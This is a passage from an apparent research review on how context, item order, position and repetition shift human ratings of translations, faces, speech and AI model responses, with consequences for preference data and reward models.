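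If the hostile text comes from the user instead, the terse reply answers abuse and may look patient. This reading is closest to what happened in Kuleshov's film, since the rater sees the reply as a reaction. It doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table, because the rater has used the hostile text to interpret the reply, yet the reply looks better for it. In *Empath* (2026), for example, a language model labelled the emotions in crisis counsellors' messages. Many of the messages, such as "That sounds really hard", seemed negative without the conversation in which they served to comfort someone. The reader was a model, so this is evidence about the wording, not about human raters. But it shows why we can't tell from the direction of a shift how a rater used the context.

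### Fixed material in different surroundings

The experiment closest to a rater's queue used speech. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 people answering questions such as what they felt most grateful for, then cut the monologues into 2,574 usable clips, typically about 12 seconds long. Some raters heard each monologue's clips in their original order, while others heard clips shuffled across speakers and topics. Eight raters in each condition judged each clip for valence and for activation, meaning how calm or excited the speaker seemed. Nearly every clip followed another clip in both conditions, so the experiment compares the effects of coherent and incoherent context.

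The story order raised the average valence rating from 5.26 to 5.37. It also brought the ratings closer to the speakers' own. For recordings made after the speakers' university exams, the average distance from a speaker's own rating fell from 1.20 to 1.12 for valence and from 1.82 to 1.67 for activation. The improvements were smaller for recordings made during the exams. These gains may partly be because the speakers reported their feelings once per monologue rather than once per clip, and someone who hears a monologue in order is better placed to judge it as a whole.

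Raters in the story condition also agreed with one another slightly less. Jaiswal and colleagues report that their agreement figure for valence, which appears to measure how far apart the ratings were, rose from 1.07 to 1.14. They suggest that context influences some people more than others. The ratings in the story condition were still closer to what the speakers said they felt, even though lower agreement is usually a warning sign in annotation.

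Some written posts show larger changes, but most show none. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared judgments of 10,000 online comments with and without the preceding comment. "Keep the hell out" sounds abusive until the reader learns that it answered a request for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Context can also make a comment seem worse. About 37% of raters called "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic when they saw it alone, but 80% did when they saw that it answered "Oh Don you are soooo predictable." With context, the share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Part of this is chance, because ten people judged each comment alone and only five others judged it in context. When Xenos and colleagues used these shares to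 label each comment as toxic or not, 94.7% of the comments had the same label with and without context.

A dataset of about 8,000 tweets avoids the problem of different raters, since the same group judged the tweets twice, three months apart. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reports that 12% of the verdicts changed when raters could see up to five earlier tweets, mostly from toxic to harmless. One of the three researchers then reviewed all 1,070 changes and found that the context was necessary in 55% of them, the original verdict had been wrong anyway in 21%, and the tweet was unclear either way in 14%. In the remaining 10%, the context had apparently misled the raters. They excused, for example, a tweet that called someone "a disgusting excuse for a human" once they saw that the thread was about sexual assault. The percentages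 are one person's judgment, but they suggest that even relevant context sometimes misleads raters.

Removing the context can also change a rater's reading. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, had people rate the same film recommendations from 40 dialogues after seeing none, some or all of the preceding conversation. Raters who saw none of it called more of the recommendations relevant, apparently because they had no information that counted against them. Seeing the whole conversation raised agreement on relevance from 0.53 to 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but lowered agreement on usefulness from 0.64 to 0.56. For usefulness, raters also saw the user's next message, which could be hard to reconcile with the earlier conversation.

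None of this happens unless raters read the context. In preliminary experiments for *Toxicity Detection* (2020), crowdworkers who saw several earlier comments tended to ignore all of them. The researchers addressed this by asking whether the comment just before was less, more or equally toxic than the one being rated. That question gets raters to read the earlier comment, but it also asks them to compare the two, and under the inclusion/exclusion model, comparison turns context into a standard.

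### Who the reader thinks wrote it

One output might affect how a rater reads the next by changing the rater's idea of the author. This can happen only if beliefs about authorship can change a reading. Experiments with authorship labels test that condition without showing the rater an earlier output.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles. In 2025 they asked 556 people to compare passages from the book with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles and choose the better match for each style. Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. In Bradley–Terry terms, swapping the labels changed the difference between the two passages by about 0.56, enough to turn an even choice into 64–36. Some of this may be due to Queneau's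 fame, since the label for the human text named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels, but only on AI models. In the main experiment, thirteen models had shown the same bias more strongly than people, with a shift of 34.3 percentage points compared with 13.7, so using a model as the judge does not guard against it.

Labels also affect how much empathy people find in a reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which a model replied to participants' accounts of emotional experiences. Participants found the replies more empathic when they believed a person had written them, and less empathic if they suspected that the person had used AI. A class project by Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, used 272 people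 and a different model, and found a somewhat larger effect than the original (Cohen's *d* of 0.47, compared with 0.34).

The effect is weaker when people judge advice meant for somebody else, as raters usually do. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, labelled as written by a human or an AI. Their first experiment, with 641 people, found no reliable effect of the label. In a second, with 500 people and the label on every page, advice labelled as human scored 3.91 out of 5 for overall quality and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. The human label also made the author seem more likely to share the friend's feelings, but it had no reliable effect on whether the author seemed to understand them or want to help. The text mattered more than the label, as advice actually written by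 a model scored 4.05 for quality and advice written by people scored 3.46.

These label experiments vary whether readers think a human or an AI wrote a text, but raters of model responses generally know that a machine wrote them all. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all the interviewees regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation. A preceding output is unlikely to convince a rater that a person wrote the next one, but it might change the rater's idea of which kind of model wrote it, such as a careful one or an evasive one. The label experiments make that plausible, though they did not compare one kind of AI with another.

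### Information and contamination

Context should affect a rating when it is part of what the rater is judging. A joke about funerals may be fine if the user has just made one, and cruel if the user has just mentioned a death in the family, so a rater should judge it differently in the two conversations. But if someone in the rater's previous task had lost a parent, that doesn't make the joke any crueller, and letting it affect the rating would contaminate the rating.

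In the formula, *r*(*x*, *A*) should reflect everything that belongs to the conversation, and *c* is the lift a response gets from anything else. A rough test is whether the user who receives the response would have seen the same context. Earlier turns of the conversation therefore count as information, while the rater's previous task counts as contamination because the user never saw it.

A rival response is harder to classify. The rater needs it to say which of the two is better, and it can supply useful information. If one answer warns that two medicines interact and the other doesn't, the rater may notice the omission only because of the warning, but the omission is still a real fault. But if a gushing rival makes a plain answer seem unfriendly, a user who received only the plain answer might never see it that way. The same applies when several responses appear on one screen.

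A user who regenerates an answer has seen the first attempt, so it is fair for them to judge the second as a follow-up. But it is not fair for the developer to store that judgment as a rating of the second answer on its own, because the data then leaves out the first attempt, which is relevant context.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested how such a mismatch affects a trained system. When the system judged each clip in isolation, its average error for valence was 1.20 on ratings from the story order and 1.13 on ratings from the shuffled order. For activation, the error was smaller on the story-order ratings, but the difference was not reliable. When the system was also given the four preceding clips, its error for activation fell by 10.5% on the story-order ratings and by only 4.4% on the shuffled ones. For valence, it fell by a little over 8% on both. At least for activation, then, part of the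 apparent error in the story-order ratings reflected context that the raters had seen but the system had not been given.

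## How the previous item affects the next label

Raters have the least reason to connect two outputs when one comes from the previous task in their queue, but the influence of that task is the easiest to study. Researchers can look for carryover, the influence of one rating task on the next, in ordinary annotation records if these show who labelled what and in which order. Studies of translations, faces, voices and reviews have mostly found carryover. The effect is usually small, its direction depends on the task, and tiredness or a rater's habits can produce much the same pattern.

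### The lag regression

The usual method predicts each label from the label that the same rater gave just before it. Write *Y*ₜ for the rater's label on the current item, *Y*ₜ₋₁ for their label on the previous one, and *G*ₜ for the current item's reference score, such as an expert's rating. The equation is then

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \text{error}$$

The coefficient β₁ measures carryover. It is the change in the current label when the previous label is one point higher and the reference score stays the same. The reference score has to be in the equation because a good item may follow another good one by chance, and a rater would then give two high scores in a row because both items deserved them.

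A positive β₁ means labels move towards the previous label, which could be assimilation, and a negative β₁ means they move away from it, which could be contrast. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum predicts the log odds of a "yes" instead of a score.

Differences in leniency between raters can produce a positive β₁ without any carryover. Suppose every item deserves 50, but one rater gives everything 70 and another gives everything 30. In the combined data, each rating equals the same rater's previous rating, so β₁ equals 1 even though the previous item had no effect on either rater.

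Subtracting each rater's own average removes this problem but creates a small error in the other direction. If one of a rater's ten scores is above their average, the other nine must average slightly below it, so a rater with no carryover would show a β₁ of about −0.11. With 100 scores, the figure is about −0.01. Subtracting the average doesn't help if leniency changes within a session. A rater who is generous before lunch and harsh afterwards gives similar scores to neighbouring items, which makes β₁ positive again.

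### Four crowdsourced datasets

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) applied this regression to four sets of labels from paid online workers. Two of the tasks had yes-or-no answers. In textual entailment, workers read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first. In event ordering, they judged which of two events happened first. Ten workers labelled each batch of 20 entailment items or 10 event-ordering items. To allow for leniency, the regression included each worker's share of "true" answers on all the other items.

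In both tasks, workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time were less likely to answer "true" if their previous answer was "true". The coefficient for the previous answer was −0.169 for entailment and −0.567 for event ordering. If such a worker had a 50% chance of answering "true" after answering "false", the chance after answering "true" would be about 46% for entailment and 36% for event ordering. Among all workers, including those who gave the same answer throughout, neither coefficient was reliable. Mathur and colleagues describe both of these coefficients as negative, but they report +0.198 for event ordering.

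In the third task, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for valence. No single emotion showed a reliable effect. With all the ratings combined, the coefficient was −0.03, but it shrank to −0.01 and was no longer reliable among workers whose ratings correlated reasonably well with the experts'. This is weak evidence against carryover, because there were only 100 headlines. Workers also gave six other ratings between consecutive ratings of the same emotion, which may have interrupted any influence.

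The fourth task, scoring machine translations, is the most similar to rating model responses. Workers used a 100-point slider to judge how much of a reference translation's meaning each output preserved. The researchers included repeats and deliberately damaged translations in each batch of 100 to identify careless workers. Mathur and colleagues put every worker's scores on a common scale by subtracting that worker's average and dividing by the standard deviation. They used the average of at least 15 good workers' scores as the reference score.

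Here the dependence was positive. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next rose by 0.030 standard deviations for good workers and by 0.192 for workers whom the researchers had rejected for poor quality. The rejected workers' scores also followed the reference scores much less closely, and someone who barely judges the translation may well choose a number near the last one.

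Among good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues think the workers were still learning how to use the scale at the start. Rejected workers showed no such decline, perhaps because they weren't trying to learn the scale.

### Why averaging did not remove the effect

Mathur and colleagues also divided the translations into three groups by the score of the preceding translation. Translations that followed a high-scored one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scored one. Averaging five workers' scores reduced the gap to 0.14, and averaging 15 reduced it only to 0.12.

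Averaging the scores of 15 workers did little to remove the effect of the previous translation, because all the workers on a batch saw the translations in the same order. If a translation followed a terrible one, it did so for everybody, so *c*, in the notation introduced earlier, was nearly the same for all 15 workers and remained in their average. Averaging does reduce independent errors, because one person's mistakes offset another's. If 15 workers make independent errors of about the same size, the typical error in their average is roughly a quarter of one worker's.

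The coefficient of 0.030 is probably too low because the reference score was an average from workers who had seen the translations in the same order. That score already contained part of the carryover, which the regression attributed to the quality of the translation. The gap of 0.12 isn't adjusted for the quality of the current translation, so it is reliable only if the random order spread good translations evenly.

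Agreement between raters doesn't reveal a shift they all share, and such a shift may even make the data look better by raising agreement. In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels* (Shen, Lapedriza and Picard, 2019), 49 people judged how positive or negative faces looked. Agreement beyond chance was 0.250 when raters all saw the faces in the same order and 0.219 when they saw them in one of five orders. The difference is small, and a second measure of disagreement showed no reliable difference, but higher agreement is what one would expect if seeing the same order led raters to make the same errors.

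Mathur and colleagues propose giving each worker a separate random order, so that the shifts differ between workers and average out like other noise. They expect even a shared order to have only a small effect on the overall scores of translation systems, because each system's outputs follow good and bad ones about equally often. They worry more about the scores of individual translations, which developers use to train automatic metrics. Reward models also learn from labels on individual responses. They also point out that someone could lower a system's score by always placing its output after a bad one.

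### Faces, voices and reviews

The labelling experiment closest to Kuleshov's design comes from Shen and colleagues. They showed online workers the same neutral face after two to four clearly positive or clearly negative faces, with about ten people in each condition. After runs of two, 57% of the neutral faces had a higher average rating in the positive condition and 31% in the negative condition. The figures were 50% and 43% for runs of three, and 58% and 38% for runs of four.

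This result leans slightly towards assimilation. No single face showed a reliable difference, and some faces consistently looked more positive after negative ones, as contrast would predict. The context also consisted of other people's faces, so participants could not read the neutral face as a reaction to a scene, as Kuleshov's viewers did. Shen and colleagues found that ratings correlated with the rater's previous label, but the rater's general leniency could explain this. Ratings also had a mostly positive correlation with the expression the previous face was designed to show, which leniency could not explain, but this correlation was not reliable.

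A much larger study, *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 890,851 annotations of short speech clips from podcasts. Each rater heard clips in their own random order, and the study compared each rating with the average that other people gave the same clip. Raters who had given only very low scores in the previous two minutes tended to score the next clip lower than other people did, and those who had given only very high scores tended to score it higher. On a seven-point valence scale, for example, ratings that followed scores of 1, 1 and 2 averaged 0.69 points below those of other raters.

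That is a large shift, but the comparison doesn't account for some raters being more lenient than others. Someone who has just given three clips a 1 or a 2 is probably a harsh rater and would score the fourth clip below other people's average whatever came before it. Mathur and colleagues adjusted for each worker's habits to guard against this problem. Without a similar adjustment, we can't tell from the podcast data how much of the 0.69 is carryover.

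Product reviews seem to show contrast instead. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, ran 17 experimental conditions with 1,640 people, most of whom scored food reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). People who began with the most positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and people who began with the most negative ones gave higher scores. The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Taking the three most positive reviews out of a set of 20 leaves a set that is more negative on average, and Toker and colleagues don't explain whether they compared scores for the same later reviews.

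In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked people to score texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), then had two of them score 250 texts again four months later. In an interview afterwards, one annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row they might have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so scored the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is a plausible description of how contrast feels to a rater, but it is one person's recollection, and Gailit and colleagues did not test it against the scores.

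The yes-or-no tasks showed negative dependence, while scores for translations and speech showed positive dependence. The type of label may have little to do with this difference, because the tasks differ in so many other ways. The reviews also don't fit the explanation that rating scales encourage people to stay near the last number and yes-or-no questions encourage them to alternate.

### Changes over a session

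Labels can also change over a session without any influence from one item on the next. In the tweet study by Beck and colleagues, 908 people in the United States each labelled a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and they gradually used both labels less. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet "hate speech" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it "offensive language". The tweets were in random order, so the later ones should not have been milder.

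The steady decline across the batch looks more like fatigue than an effect of neighbouring tweets. In a random order, the tweet before the fiftieth is on average as hateful as the tweet before the second, so any influence of one tweet on the next should shift labels by about the same amount throughout the batch.

Results from different screen layouts support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Beck and colleagues tested five layouts, including one that put both questions on the same screen and one that asked about hate speech in all 50 tweets before asking about offensive language in any. The decline was reliable in five of the ten combinations of layout and question. The pattern didn't match what the researchers expected from context effects, but every layout required the same work, two labels for each of 50 tweets. Differences in layout can also affect classifiers trained on the labels.

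But context can accumulate. Someone who has read 40 abusive tweets may judge the next one against all of them, which would also make later tweets seem milder. To separate this from fatigue, researchers would have to show the same tweet early to some people and late to others, and vary how abusive the preceding tweets were. Beck and colleagues used one fixed order per batch, so they could do neither. They also acknowledge that a fault in the randomisation could have caused the decline.

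Rater fatigue can look like assimilation. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over the project, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, while agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The researchers suspect that the students were labelling on autopilot, although runs lengthened consistently for only two of them. A lag regression on such data could give a positive β₁ even if the previous tweet had no effect on how anyone read the next one.

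Some people's accuracy changes unevenly over a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes two people who sorted images into ten categories. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. The other improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose them because their accuracy changed clearly, so they aren't typical. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one of two annotators applied the label "annoying" more often in the second batch than in the first. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator's standard apparently changed between labelling days.

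### Telling the explanations apart

Five explanations can account for most of these results, and a single lag coefficient can't distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the previous item | Labels move away from the previous item's quality | The same item after good and bad items, with raters told how common each kind is |
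| Anchoring on the previous score | Labels stay near the last number | The same sequence with a change of scale between items |
| Expecting labels to alternate | Labels move away from the previous label, especially after a run | Groups of raters told to expect different shares of "yes" items |
| Fatigue | More errors and longer runs late in a session | The same item early and late, with timings and breaks |
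| Learning the scale | Errors and carryover are largest at the start | New and experienced raters on the same queue |

Contrast and the expectation of alternating labels are especially hard to separate because both make β₁ negative. Mathur and colleagues mention earlier evidence that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires expect alternation. A judge who has just granted two applications may feel that a third is unlikely to deserve approval, even if the earlier cases don't make it look weaker. If raters know that 90% of the items are true, a run of "true" answers should no longer seem suspicious, but contrast between the items should remain.

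Learning and fatigue can also offset each other. In the review experiments, the average error was 19% higher for the first five reviews than for the last five, which suggests that people were learning the scale. But each person scored only about 15 to 20 reviews, and in a longer session fatigue could have raised the error again. Comparing only the first and last items might then show no change.

The most useful variable to add to the lag regression is the previous item's reference score. A rater's previous label reflects their leniency, mood and tiredness as well as the item, but the reference score doesn't depend on that rater's state. If each rater sees the items in a separate random order, the previous item's quality is also unrelated to the current item's quality and to how long the rater has been working. A link between the previous item's reference score and the current label is then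 good evidence of carryover. The reference scores should come from people who saw the items in other orders, or they will contain some of the same carryover.

### Evidence from model responses

These studies measured answers, scores and emotion labels, mostly for material that wasn't written by an assistant. None measured the intent that raters attribute to an assistant's response, so even a clear carryover effect would not establish a Kuleshov effect.

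*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how much noise could obscure such an effect. People chose between two model responses shown side by side, and ten of them returned three days later to judge the same pairs. They made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the rate we would expect if every choice were independent and had an 80% chance of favoring the same response in a pair, since two such choices match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. The inconsistency may have many causes, and the study did not measure whether the preceding comparison contributed to it.

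Most preference datasets can't show whether what a rater has just seen affects the next label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that timestamps are often available, but rater identities are less reliably recorded and the content a rater saw earlier is usually missing. They suspect that distressing material changes which responses raters prefer later. This hypothesis is still untested, and they suggest testing it by looking for delayed effects of earlier tasks.

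*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight model judges on 20 fixed texts, with and without showing them earlier scores. In seven of the eight, the earlier scores pulled the new ratings towards them, and a warning to ignore those scores did not reduce the overall effect. Because the models saw a number attached to the text, this is evidence of anchoring on a score, not of how reading a different response would affect a human rater.

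## How order and repetition affect comparisons of model responses

Several research teams have varied the order of the two model responses in a pair or asked people to judge the same pair again. Order made little difference on average, but people often changed their judgment the second time, probably more often when the responses were close in quality. A Kuleshov effect could explain some of these changes, but the results don't show that one occurred.

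### Position within a pair

The clearest sign of a position effect is in a dataset that *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced for training reward models. Three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Their average rating favored Response 2, which they saw later, in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The remaining tasks averaged out to a tie. Without the ties, the split is about 53 to 47, which corresponds to an average advantage of 0.13 for Response 2 in Bradley–Terry scores.

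Raters may have favored the second response for reasons other than its position. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The preference probably didn't arise because the form lacked an "equally good" option and raters who saw no difference picked the later response. Raters also gave each response a helpfulness score before comparing the two, and they could give both the same score. Response 2 still scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. Stronger second responses and a real preference for the later one both remain possible explanations.

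Studies that controlled the order have found smaller effects. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had workers in India compare responses from 30 models in ten Indian languages, and repeated 10% of the pairs with the sides swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and the workers favoured neither side overall.

Individual raters may be less consistent than this suggests. Each verdict was a majority vote of three people, and Watts and colleagues do not say whether the same three judged both versions. If each person picks a given response 86% of the time, two majority votes will match about 90% of the time, but two judgments by one person will match only 76%. Many of the pairs were probably also easy to judge, because some models wrote ungrammatical or nonsensical text in these languages.

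de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, randomized the sides of 1,000 pairs, had three people judge each one, and found no bias towards the first or second response. If they simply compared the split with 50–50, their result implies that one side won about 50.5% of the time. With nearly 3,000 judgments, a split of 53 to 47 would very probably have shown up.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while all three model judges leaned towards it. The even split is evidence that order didn't affect people's choices only if the researchers randomized the order before people judged the pairs. Shuffling the responses afterwards would produce a split near 50% even if everyone had chosen the response they saw second.

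*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, in which people scored up to four responses to the same prompt from 1 to 100. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for other features of the text. The analysis also controlled for each response's position on the screen, but the paper does not report how much position affected ratings, so its effect cannot be compared with that of length. The paper reports order effects only for the questions in a survey that people filled in beforehand. Question order moved the answers by at most 1.4 points and had no reliable effect overall.

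Researchers can also learn little from a small position effect about whether one response changes how people read the other. Swapping the sides changes the order, but the rater still compares the same two responses. If a gushing response makes a plain one seem cold, it could do so from either side of the screen, and the rater would reach the same verdict both times. A researcher would have to pair the plain response with a different one to detect this. Order effects can also cancel out in the average. If the second response gains from following a bad one and loses from following a good one, it may still win half the time overall.

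### How often people repeat a judgment

Repeating a pair shows how much a person's judgment varies when the responses stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found conflicting scores in about 20% of the near-identical pairs in PRISM. In 44 of these conflicts, the same person scored exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once, and those scores differed by an average of 35 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases from pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves. Estimating that rate would also require knowing how many identical repeats received consistent scores.

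Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion and 14 to raters constructing a preference on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled preference. A Kuleshov effect would belong among the 14, but nobody checked what those raters had seen beforehand. The categories also depend partly on the content, so they are not independent evidence of what the raters were thinking. For example, a conflict over a greeting counts as a lack of opinion because people rarely have much of an opinion about a greeting.

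A second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, gives a better idea of how common large differences are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Because the wording changed, these differences are not purely due to raters being inconsistent.

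The repeat test closest to ordinary preference labelling is the small one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where 68% of choices stayed the same after three days. People repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had originally called one response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could easily produce a gap this large, though one would expect weak preferences to be less stable.

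These raters were judging answers to questions from their own chat histories, and half of the answers used personal details they had supplied. Their inconsistency is therefore hard to attribute to indifference, and they would probably have been at least as inconsistent in judging answers to other people's questions.

People also seem to value different things in a response on different occasions. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each person rewarded length, and found that this varied about as much between conversations as between people. The request explains some of the variation, as length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. The rest could come from mood, chance, the particular responses shown or something the person had just read.

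### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice, seconds after choosing a response, that someone has replaced it with the one they rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of responses side by side. After half of the choices, Wu showed the worker the chosen response on a new page and asked for reasons. In four of these ten cases, Wu instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that identified it as the worker's selection.

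The workers reported the switch in 9% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. In a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the switches as they happened.

One worker chose an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The other answer said that Lucifer was itself a planet. When the page then presented that answer as the worker's choice, the worker praised it as specific and accurate. This is one of the closest things to a Kuleshov effect in research on preference labels, because presenting the rejected answer as the worker's choice apparently made it look good to them. But the worker had also been asked for reasons to prefer it, so they may only have been following instructions.

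The 9% probably understates how many people noticed. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the worker explicitly said the response was not the one they had selected. Some workers gave reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning a switch. When answers to a questionnaire at the end are also counted, 40% of them showed some awareness of what had happened. Paid workers may also hesitate to tell a website it has made a mistake.

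The switch in this experiment came after the choice, so in ordinary data collection the correct label would already have been saved. A rater can choose a response for good reasons and then forget which one it was, especially when the alternative is no longer on the screen. The experiment suggests that people's explanations of their choices can be unreliable, but it doesn't show that anything they read beforehand influenced the choices.

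Wu separately tested how wrong labels affect reward models, without using the 50 workers' labels. Wu took 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels, reversed some of the labels at random and trained two reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial narrowing of the gap.

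Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model and a model trained on the original labels disagreed on 40% of new pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps, they disagreed on 23%. This is a reason to worry about context, which should mostly change labels on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas context would change only some of them, and not always from right to wrong.

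### How much of each response people read

Raters may not read all of the text they judge. De Langis and colleagues blurred the prompt and both responses, so their 300 participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. The researchers recorded which words each person uncovered, in what order and for how long. On average, people spent at least 160 milliseconds on about 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt.

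The raters did not necessarily ignore nearly half of each response, because readers normally pass over words such as "the" too quickly for them to count as read. But the skipped words were mostly towards the end, and raters skipped more of the response they went on to reject, so they apparently often made up their minds partway through. Reading with a mouse is also slower than normal reading, and some people in a pilot study complained about this, so the raters may have skipped more than they otherwise would have.

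Partial reading could make context more influential, though the recordings don't directly support this. If a response opens with a bland sentence and gives its most useful advice in the last paragraph, a rater who stops early has judged only the bland part, and a good or bad impression left by the other response may have made them stop. In the recordings, people who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and people who disagreed had read 57%.

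The recordings also show that position on the screen is a poor guide to reading order. In 54% of trials, people went back to something they had already read, and in those trials they finished on the response they chose 74% of the time. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people were checking a choice they had already made, which is more plausible than that they favoured whatever they read last.

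### Close pairs and the neutral face

In preference data, the natural counterpart of Mozzhukhin's blank face is a pair of responses that are about equally good, because context shifts the probability of choosing one over the other most when their scores are close. Suppose context raises response *A*'s Bradley–Terry score by 0.4 log-odds and leaves *B*'s unchanged. If the two scores were equal, the probability that a rater prefers *A* rises from 50% to about 60%. If *A* already led by 3, it rises only from about 95% to 97%.

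| *A*'s lead over *B* without the lift | Chance of choosing *A* without the lift | Chance with the lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.8% |

The same lift changes about 10% of labels when the pair is tied and less than 1% when *A* is far ahead. So even if context changed how raters read every response equally, most of the changed labels would be on close pairs.

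In a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu recounts, people chose from four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Model judges show a similar pattern, since position affects them most when the responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

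The HelpSteer2-Preference data also fits this, but only loosely. Raters called Response 2 slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 slightly better in 14.8%. This 3.7-point gap makes up nearly three quarters of the total lean towards Response 2. If stronger models had written many more of the second responses, strong preferences might have made up a larger share of the lean.

Earlier evidence about closeness comes from Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*. They proposed a measure called separability, which estimates how easy it is to tell two models apart from their answers to a given prompt. Write *S*(*A*, *A*) for the average similarity between different answers from model *A*, *S*(*B*, *B*) for the same figure for model *B*, and *S*(*A*, *B*) for the average similarity between an answer from *A* and an answer from *B*. Separability is then

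$$\delta = \max\big(S(A,A),\, S(B,B)\big) - S(A,B)$$

If similarity is 0.8 among *A*'s answers, 0.6 among *B*'s and 0.3 between the two models' answers, separability is 0.5. If the similarity between the two models' answers is 0.7 instead, separability is only 0.1, and a rater will struggle to tell which model wrote which answer.

To test the measure, Ghosh and colleagues had raters read a news article or a dialogue and then compare five pairs of summaries of it. Each pair contained one new summary from each model. On 100 news articles, raters picked the same model all five times only 46% of the time. Even a rater who preferred one model in 86% of comparisons would pick it all five times only 47% of the time. Consistency rose with separability. Most sets of five included choices for both models when separability was 0.2 or lower, but fewer than half did when it was around 0.4.

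These were not exact repeats, so a rater who switched to the other model may have correctly judged its latest summary to be better. Separability also measures how similar the texts are, not how close they are in quality. Two answers about a medicine can be nearly identical in wording but very different in quality if one of them gives a fatal dose. And two models whose answers vary a lot can have low separability even though any two answers look quite different.

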